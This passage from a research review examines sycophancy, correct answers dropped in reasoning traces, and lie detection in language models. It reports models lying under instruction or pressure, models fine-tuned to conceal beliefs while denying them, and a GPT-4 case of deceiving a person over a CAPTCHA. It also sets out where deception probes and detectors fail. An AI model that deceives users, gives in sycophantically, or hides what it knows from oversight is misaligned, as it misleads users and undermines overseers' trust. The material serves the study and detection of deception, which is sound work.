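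In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks about events at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. After each sentence of the model's thinking, Duszenko measured

log [P(right answer) / P(suggested answer)].

At the fifth sentence, which refers to the tsunami, the log of the ratio between the right answer's probability and the suggestion's fell from 5.4 to −2.4. With natural logarithms, this means the right answer went from about 220 times as probable as the suggestion to about one-eleventh as probable.

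To find such turning points systematically, Duszenko had the model complete its thinking 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. In the main analysis, a sentence counted as a "sycophantic anchor" if including it lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement with the user contained an anchor. Only 13% of the correct traces had a sentence that raised the share by that much, but the share has little room to rise when the model is already mostly right.

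Linear probes were 74% to 85% accurate at distinguishing sentences that tipped a model towards the user from those that tipped it towards the right answer. Duszenko also compared probes with a classifier given only the words of the sentence, using a lower threshold of 20 points.

| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
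| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Llama was the only model whose hidden states added much information beyond the text. Duszenko suggests that Falcon stores the signal in a part of its architecture that the probes didn't read, but the experiment didn't test this.

At the end of the prompt, before any thinking, the probes were only 55% to 68% accurate, which suggests that the models mostly shifted towards the user's answer while thinking. Small neural networks could also predict the log ratio from the hidden states, explaining up to 74% of its variation. This comes closer to tracking the right answer, but the ratio is calculated from the output probabilities. When a model favours the user's answer, an accurate prediction of the ratio does too, so it can't show whether the model still holds the right answer.

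### Following the right answer through the layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tracked the right answer itself. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time, although this includes questions they might have got wrong anyway.

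To see when the preference changed, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer. They then scored each option x from its logit l:

score(x) = (l_x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

If the four options have logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their scores are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, no option had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The right answer pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19 if the user had given no opinion. When the prompt included a wrong opinion, the right answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer became dominant.

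This looks like overwriting, or more precisely like a right answer that never fully forms. But an average over many questions can hide cases in which the right answer led for a few layers. The logit lens also finds only information already in the form the output step uses. Wang and colleagues then copied a hidden state from the neutral run into the run with the opinion, which reduced agreement with the user. In Llama they did this at the last layer, so they may only have copied the answer, which is also a weakness of Ding and Zhang's result.

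*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models that switched answers were confident in their wrong answers, and that simple recalibration didn't restore their original answers. So a misplaced cut-off, which explained many wrong verdicts on logic puzzles, doesn't seem to be the cause here.

The most direct evidence that the right answer survives comes from a small test of Minerva-7B in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026). Misleading prompts led the model to answer 29 of 125 questions wrongly. In 25 of these cases, the true answer's token was among the ten highest-ranked tokens somewhere in the later layers, though it ranked first in only five. Unlike a method that detects whether the model gave in, this one recovers the answer itself. The evidence would be stronger if equally plausible wrong answers rarely made the top ten. A question about Australia's capital,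 for example, could put both "Canberra" and "Melbourne" there merely because they are Australian cities.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, searched the attention heads of twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for a signal that the user is wrong. The heads that responded most to whether a user's opinion was wrong were largely the ones that responded most to whether a standalone statement was false, with a median overlap of 67%. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%).

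Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. The experiment clearly shows that these heads help Gemma resist wrong opinions, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when Gemma gives in, because the comparison of heads covers all prompts with a wrong opinion and Gemma usually didn't agree with those opinions. Another model, Qwen3-8B, also kept its accuracy when Pandey switched off the shared heads, but that accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing on a balanced true-or-false test. A model could also detect that "Sydney" is the wrong answer for the capital of Australia without representing "Canberra" as the right one.

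The heads survived training against sycophancy. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B differ only in post-training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

### When a truth probe reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found results that look more like the model's internal answer being overwritten. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers and applied it to Gemma 3 27B at different points in scripted conversations. In one script, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its ratings of basic science facts stayed roughly the same.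 The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%.

However, a model may still hold the right answer when a probe's output reverses. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it almost always scored conversations where the bit was 0 above those where it was 1. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could likewise track the answer the model is about to give, and reverse when the model gives in to a user, even if the right answer is still recoverable. But in the main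 experiments the prompt stated the bit, so the successful probe may only have read a copy of it.

Lampinen and colleagues partly addressed this by including training examples in which the user asks for the opposite of every true answer, but their probe still reversed. However, in a script where two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's ratings flipped back and forth as the model took each side, which fits role-play better than a lasting loss of knowledge.

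In a stronger test, the user would suggest wrong answers to questions whose right answer isn't in the prompt. Researchers would train a probe on right and wrong answers under pressure, then measure K on new questions, with the user's suggestion among the candidates. The result would count as hidden knowledge only if the probe's K were also higher than that of P(True) and the other external scores. None of these studies does all of this.

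### When giving in is reasonable

A user's statement can be evidence, and a model that took it into account would sometimes be right to change its answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and users pick the right one 70% of the time. If a user disagrees with the model, the odds in favour of the model's answer should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × 0.3 / 0.7.

A model that was 90% sure should still be about 79% sure and keep its answer. A model that was 60% sure should fall to about 39% and switch. When it switches, its hidden states should also favour the new answer, so overwriting the old one can reflect a sensible update. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses a distinction from social psychology between informational and normative influence. Informational influence means treating other people's judgements as evidence, which can lead to "private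 acceptance". Normative influence means going along with a group to gain approval.

Some results are consistent with reasonable updating. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with and without reasoning. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models adopted a wrong suggestion more often when their original answer had been wrong, and they were presumably less sure of those answers. In 21 of 24, they followed a suggestion from "a Stanford professor" more often than the user's own.

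Other results fit this explanation poorly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, yet "I believe" produced 13.6 points more agreement on average than "they believe". *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* found that models switched from right to wrong answers 66.5% of the time when the wrong answer appeared in the prompt without a speaker. The rate was 79.4% when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to a panel of experts and 10.3% when the researchers only asked again. The models may have treated any answer in the prompt as evidence, but an unattributed claim should carry much less weight than the agreement of several experts.

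The user in Genadi and colleagues' experiment objected to every answer without offering evidence. Gemma changed from right to wrong on 21% of all questions and from wrong to right on 11%, so it would have been more accurate if it had kept its original answers. A single conversation doesn't show that this user always objects, but Gemma's developers could measure how often real users' objections are correct and train it to respond accordingly.

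## Finding correct answers that a reasoning model reached and dropped

Even when no user has objected, a reasoning model's written thinking, or trace, sometimes contains the right answer while its final answer is wrong or missing. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Asked for the largest eight-digit number in base 2, written in base 10, the model correctly identified the number as 11111111, added up 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, and got 255. It then wrote one doubt after another, starting with whether "eight-digit" might mean something else, and never gave a final answer.

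This copy of the model was quantized, which means it stored its weights with less precision (here 3 bits each) to save memory. The full-precision model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens.

The 255 is in the text, so finding it doesn't require a probe. It is harder to tell whether the model knew that 255 was right, because a model that tries many answers will sometimes produce the right one without being able to recognize it.

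### How to search a trace

One method is to split the reasoning trace wherever the model changes course, usually at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and look for an answer in each piece. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, using a second model to extract the answers and mark them as right or wrong.

Many pieces of a reasoning trace contain no explicit answer, so other researchers ask the model for one. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) copied the trace every 512 tokens, ended the thinking in the copy, and had the model answer immediately, while the original trace continued unaffected. The number of dropped answers they found depended on how often they asked. In 240 traces, they found five when they asked every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they asked every 256.

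Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, instead let the model finish its reasoning from each breakpoint and took the most frequent answer. On one problem this gave the correct answer, 96, while the original trace had ended with 50. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the method raised accuracy by up to 13 points, or about four problems. The comparison was with a single answer, which a majority vote over separate attempts often beats too.

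A judge can also read the trace. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one "correct thought". This count can include responses in which the model never reached the right answer, because the judges were shown that answer and only had to decide whether a line of thought could lead to it. In a test, the judges also accepted about 18% of wrong thoughts. If their errors were independent, they would have an 86% chance of accepting at least one thought in a response with ten wrong ones (1 − 0.82¹⁰).

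*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method for puzzles. A model labels each step of the trace, for example as deriving a result, making an assumption or rejecting one. An ordinary program then uses the labels to reconstruct the state of the puzzle after each step and checks it against the rules, so it can detect when the reasoning model has a complete, correct solution.

### Right answers in failed attempts

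Li and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B on logic grids, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which players combine numbers to make 24. Depending on the puzzle, between a sixth and a third of the failed runs contained a correct solution. After reaching it, the model searched for another solution or started rechecking, which they call a post-answer attempt. Most of these runs ended with a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. Some of the runs that hit the token limit might have recovered with a larger budget, but the model rarely returned to a solution it had abandoned.

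Most post-answer attempts occurred in runs that ended correctly. A run that contained one had much lower odds of ending wrong than a similar run without one (odds ratio 0.08), partly by definition, because only a run that has found a correct solution can contain a post-answer attempt.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, examined 293 failed attempts at visual puzzles by three open-weight models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. Another model labelled the attempts, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of 50. In 68% of the attempts, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned their mistake in 89% of attempts but had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. (*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in wrong answers about images, where the right option led slightly before the reasoning began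 and had fallen behind a quarter of the way through.)

In 58 attempts (19.8%), the model worked out all or most of the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of these, it went back to its first belief. In one puzzle, the model had to predict where a falling block would land. It calculated the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted the cell it had chosen first because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

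The model described details that were not on the screen in 86% of those 36 attempts, compared with 55% of the attempts in which it never questioned its belief. Invented details also became more common as the reasoning got longer, which may explain part of the difference.

Early mistakes tend to persist in mathematics as well. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer competition problems after only the first step of its reasoning. When that early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop was also large among problems of similar difficulty, ranging from 33% for the easiest group to 43% for the hardest, which suggests that it didn't occur only because hard problems cause both early and final errors.

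### From failed attempts to all attempts

Studies that look only at failures can't show how often a model drops a right answer it has reached, because they leave out the runs that kept it. Lotfi and colleagues report enough to calculate this rate. They had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into four categories: dropped right answers, which they call overthinking; logical errors, where the plan was wrong from early on; arithmetic errors; and formatting and other errors. The table covers 500 mathematics problems. The last column rests on the assumption that every trace with a right final answer also reached that answer in its reasoning.

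| Version of the model | Wrong answers | Right answer dropped | Share of wrong answers | Share of traces that reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 | 26% | 4% |
| 3-bit (GPTQ method) | 142 | 39 | 27% | 10% |
| 4-bit (FlatQuant method) | 168 | 64 | 38% | 16% |
| 3-bit (AWQ method) | 265 | 139 | 52% | 37% |

In the full-precision model, a quarter of the errors occurred after the model had reached the right answer and dropped it, but it kept the right answer about 96% of the time once it had reached it. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same rate by a different method. They selected 379 places in reasoning traces where the same model would have answered correctly, regardless of how the trace ended, and continued four times from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and all four continuations kept the right answer in 348 of the 379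 cases.

The heavily quantized versions dropped many correct answers they had reached, and doubt seems to be part of the cause. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 tokens such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". In the AWQ version, this reduced dropped answers from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194. Lowering the logits of random tokens did not reduce dropped answers. In the full-precision model, accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 85.8%, even with the best of eight penalty strengths.

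### Continuing also rescues wrong answers

The benefit of stopping a model early is

gain from stopping = c − f,

where c is the chance that its current answer is right and f is the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. Suppose c is 70%, and continuing loses 4% of the right answers but corrects 20% of the wrong ones. Then f is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 73.2%, so stopping would cost about 3 points. Yet about one in ten of the runs that ended wrong would have held the right answer at that moment.

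Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 8.5 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens among a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces that were still running. A perfect stopping rule with access to the right answers would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points for that model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the practical rules they tested both improved accuracy and saved tokens.

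They also interrupted 90 traces that contained a right answer with a sentence claiming that a particular wrong answer was correct. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time. When it could continue, it was right 94% of the time, about as often as without the interruption. The immediate answers alone would have suggested that the model had usually lost the right answer.

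Recovery is less likely when the trace contains no earlier correct reasoning. Liao and colleagues started the thinking with a complete solution whose result was either right or slightly altered, followed by "Alternatively". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ended with the right answer 94.8% of the time when given the right result and 28.5% of the time when given the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Qwen3-8B probably drops right answers less often in ordinary use, because the added "Alternatively" prompts the model to reconsider.

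### Probes on intermediate answers

If hidden states show which intermediate answer is right, a classifier trained on them could signal when to stop reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect correct answers from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each segment of a reasoning trace. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A classifier trained on the mathematics problems reached 0.63 on the logic puzzles.

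The researchers then stopped the mathematics traces at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. Compared with full traces, this used about 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A cut-off of 90% used 19% fewer tokens and left accuracy unchanged. The researchers conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are right but doesn't use this information efficiently.

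The savings are useful, but they are weak evidence of suppressed knowledge. If the model had often abandoned right answers that the probe could recognise, stopping at those answers should have raised accuracy. The AUC also compares answers to different problems, so the probe could do well by recognising easy problems. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, and many probably repeated an earlier answer. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers within the same trace, and would test an output-based score such as P(True) on the same task.

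### Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer

A model can also work out more than its trace shows. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors at the start of the thinking. Given the error 3 + 4 = 6, the 32-billion-parameter model never corrected it and concluded its thinking with $20, but then gave the right answer, $18. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models silently corrected the error in this way in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B silently corrected 20% and openly corrected 43%.

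Phan and colleagues attribute silent corrections to a hidden ability to detect errors. The corrections also occurred on new, unpublished problems, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. They persisted when the researchers hid the question before the final answer, or made the answer begin with a reference to the thinking. But a model could still redo the sum from numbers in the trace as it writes its answer, without having noticed the first mistake.

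Without planted errors, the models gave a right answer after wrong thinking in at most 1.9% of all traces. Wrong thinking was rare, however, so on school mathematics problems these cases made up between 5% and 11% of the traces whose thinking ended wrong. The models gave a wrong answer after right thinking in at most 0.7% of traces. Therefore, when these models drop a right answer, they nearly always do so during the thinking.

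### When a dropped answer counts as knowledge

A model can reach the right answer by chance. Five random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so five random guesses would include the right one only about once in 200 problems. But a model's guesses aren't random. Hammoud and colleagues found that when a model failed a problem, its answers often fluctuated, and the right one sometimes appeared only sporadically.

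The base rate should therefore come from wrong answers that are about as plausible as the right one, such as the most common wrong answers in other attempts at the same problem. If models reach and drop these wrong answers as often as the right one, finding the right answer in a trace is not evidence that the model knew it. Ding and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring that an observation or a calculation support the answer. But they examined only failed attempts, so it is unknown how often the same models work out a well-supported wrong solution and rightly reject it.

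Rerunning the model from the point where the right answer appears is a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues did this at 12 points where the model would have answered correctly but the original trace ended wrong. New continuations kept the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 98% at the other points. Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing an answer only if it is right more often than not, so by their rule the model narrowly fails to know these answers. If a model kept the right answer in 98% of reruns, there would be a much stronger case that it knew the answer, and losing it once would be due to chance in sampling.

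## Detecting statements a model knows to be false

When researchers told GPT-3.5 to lie about the capital of France, it answered "New York City". GPT-3.5 normally gets this question right, so the error didn't come from a lack of knowledge. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

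Researchers need the second condition to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, since both can use the same words. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may be lying or may have the fact wrong, and only separate evidence of what it knows can show which. That evidence usually comes from the model's answers in another conversation, so the knowledge isn't hidden in the strict sense. A lie detector has to find a sign, during or just after the false statement, that the model would deny the statement in other circumstances.

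*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) sets a stricter condition, counting a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false when making it. For example, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying if it still believes the sky is blue, but not if it has come to believe the new claim or says "green" as a reflex.

### MASK: asking first neutrally, then under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models contradict their own neutral answers. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that can be checked, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the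 answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief, so its answer under pressure can't count as a lie. Evasive answers under pressure don't count as lies either.

Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence, since it might reasonably change a model's beliefs. Their definition of lying requires an intent to deceive, but they built that intent into the scenarios and didn't test for it.

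Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of examples, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest, Grok 2 the highest and GPT-4o at 45%. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. As a check, the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 84% of the time.

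Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the second correlation. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples where the model lies, so a model scores higher when it has no consistent belief on more of the examples. If two models each lie in half the cases where they have a belief, one with beliefs on 40% of the examples scores 0.80 and one with beliefs on 90% scores 0.55. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often.

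### Probes for false statements

MASK requires several conversations about the same fact, while a probe could in principle flag a lie from a single response. Azaria and Mitchell gave a reason to expect this to work. A sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a description of it as an old misconception, so a model needs to register that the sentence is false to predict the next words well. But their experiments tested only whether a probe could detect false statements, not whether the model would otherwise have denied them.

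Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences. At one late layer, a probe trained on other topics classified 82% of statements about science correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it got 37% right, well below chance. This result would be expected if the probe responded to the association between the earth, orbiting and the sun but not to the word "doesn't". Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 57%.

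The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did no better, at 50% to 57%. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to 1. A probe can do this perfectly without any information about truth, by giving every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated one a 0. At two of the three layers tested, the probes nearly did this, averaging at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones.

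Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more varied training data would help but not solve the problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know. For such statements, "true" is nearly the same as "true and widely believed" or "true and easy to look up", and a probe could learn any of these. Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. They compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what he believes.

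### Probes for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest, instead of whether a statement was true or false. They put the same factual statements after both instructions, so the probe learns whatever difference the instruction makes inside the model, which may or may not have to do with lying. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over the response's tokens. They set the cut-off so that it should flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests.

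They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this cut-off. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce the figure only by copying what looked like an error in the published code. The code set the cut-off from the top 1% of tokens, pooled across ordinary responses, instead of the top 1% of responses. Long responses contribute more tokens, so the two cut-offs can differ. With the cut-off based on responses, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

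If lies are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can make most of a detector's alarms wrong. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, a detector with that false alarm rate that catches 73% of lies would flag 73 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

The cut-off also comes from ordinary requests, and honest answers in tense situations may score higher. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) instead set cut-offs from the honest answers in each test. At a 1% false alarm rate, each of the six detectors they examined this way caught less than half of the lies from every one of four models.

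### When a lie and an honest answer are identical

Al Zami and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote. In its hardest test, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUC of 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B's answers, meaning it usually rated the honest answers as more dishonest than the lies. But 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial as a lie gave an AUC of 0.916 without using hidden states.

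To remove this shortcut, the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They then looked for a direction in the model's hidden states that reflects whether it knows the answer. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each. The direction was the average hidden state for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones.

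This direction, which was built without using any lies by the model, separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. The evidence is imperfect because a classifier that saw only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, and the lies and honest denials in the test also answered different questions. If the direction does track knowledge, it detects only that the model knows an answer, and identifying a lie also requires the denial in the text.

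### Asking unrelated questions afterwards

Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a method that detects lies without using hidden states. After a suspected lie, they ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, returning to the same point in the conversation before each one. A logistic regression turns the 48 answers into a probability that the statement was a lie. Some questions are about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" Others are factual, and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green given that the morning breeze is purple.

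The classifier was trained on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction. Without retraining, it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and, with an AUC of 0.76, on lies told to achieve a goal, such as making a sale. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it had lied would have worked less well, since it stood by its lies more than 80% of the time.

The classifier performed well with any one of the three kinds of question, including the ambiguous ones, which have no clear right answer. It therefore seems to detect a change in how the model answers, rather than a particular fact the model is withholding. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't fully understand why it works so widely.

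Cooney and colleagues tested a version with 50 questions that used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers alone. They also asked the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and trained a probe on its hidden state at the "yes" or "no", so the probe can detect a lie even when the model denies it.

### Falsehood, disobedience or role-play

The honest and dishonest examples used to train a lie detector usually differ in more than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for these other differences by having three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, and collected 8,916 responses, half true and half false.

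A detector could separate these responses perfectly just by recognising the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the same character instructions as the false ones. In three further tests, they reversed the usual link between truth and something else:

- Examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- The prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to say so.
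- The true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | False answer more probable | Character believes falsehood | False answer follows format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
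| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with an incentive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. All the older probes in the table did worse than chance on the formatting test, so they seem to respond to disobedience at least as strongly as to falsehood. This would be a serious weakness against a model that lies because someone told it to, since it is following instructions when it lies.

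The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising, but its score on the character test is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but had an AUC of only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

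Whether a model is lying when it plays a flat-earther depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count its false answers as lies because they can harm a user whatever the reason for them. A detector of deceptive intent should arguably ignore these answers, since the model is openly playing an assigned role.

A model can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably. A probe that detects only falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

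### Instructed lies and trained lies

Most of these lies come from models that were instructed or pressured to lie in their prompts. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned in training. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that induced lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

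The trained lies came from 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B, each fine-tuned to conceal something. One version assumed that the user was female. When asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, it used the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its thinking that it knew the gender, then denied knowing it in its answer.

The table compares the detectors on the two kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

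| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-dishonest instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The drop is partly due to a misplaced cut-off. The instruction probe still usually scored lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75, but the cut-off set on ordinary requests made it almost useless. Moving the cut-off would help, although the ranking had also become worse.

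The detectors' scores also dropped for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues tested an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B by giving it the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt. The instruction probe and the unrelated questions were again near chance, so they failed on this type of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened the signal this probe relies on.

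A fourth detector, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's thinking as well as its answer, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers had used the thinking to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied. The same detector scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its thinking.

### The shortage of verified natural lies

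Lies that nobody asked for or trained the model to tell would be the most useful test of a detector, but researchers have few examples. In 2023, GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be a human with a visual impairment. Single cases like this can't show how often a detector works. MASK's examples are closer to spontaneous lies than lies told on direct instruction, but in some of them the user asks the model to write disinformation, and a model that complies isn't deceiving that user.

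Training models to lie produces more examples, but it is hard to show that these models believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence of this belief for most of them. One earlier model, trained to treat the user as female while hiding that it did so, assumed that the user was male in 23% of new situations. In Cooney and colleagues' own versions, Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. These figures needn't reach 100%, because some acceptable answers don't use the user's gender.

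Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. One part of Liars' Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, which a model answers correctly in harmless contexts and wrongly under pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but if the key is wrong, a response labelled as a lie may be correct.

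To include a lie in a test, researchers must establish what the model believes, which already requires some way of detecting the lie. Even with better labelling, the tests therefore leave out lies that no current method can expose, so a detector's score may overstate how well it would work on a model that consistently hides its beliefs.

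## Testing whether vision-language models report what their image encoders hold

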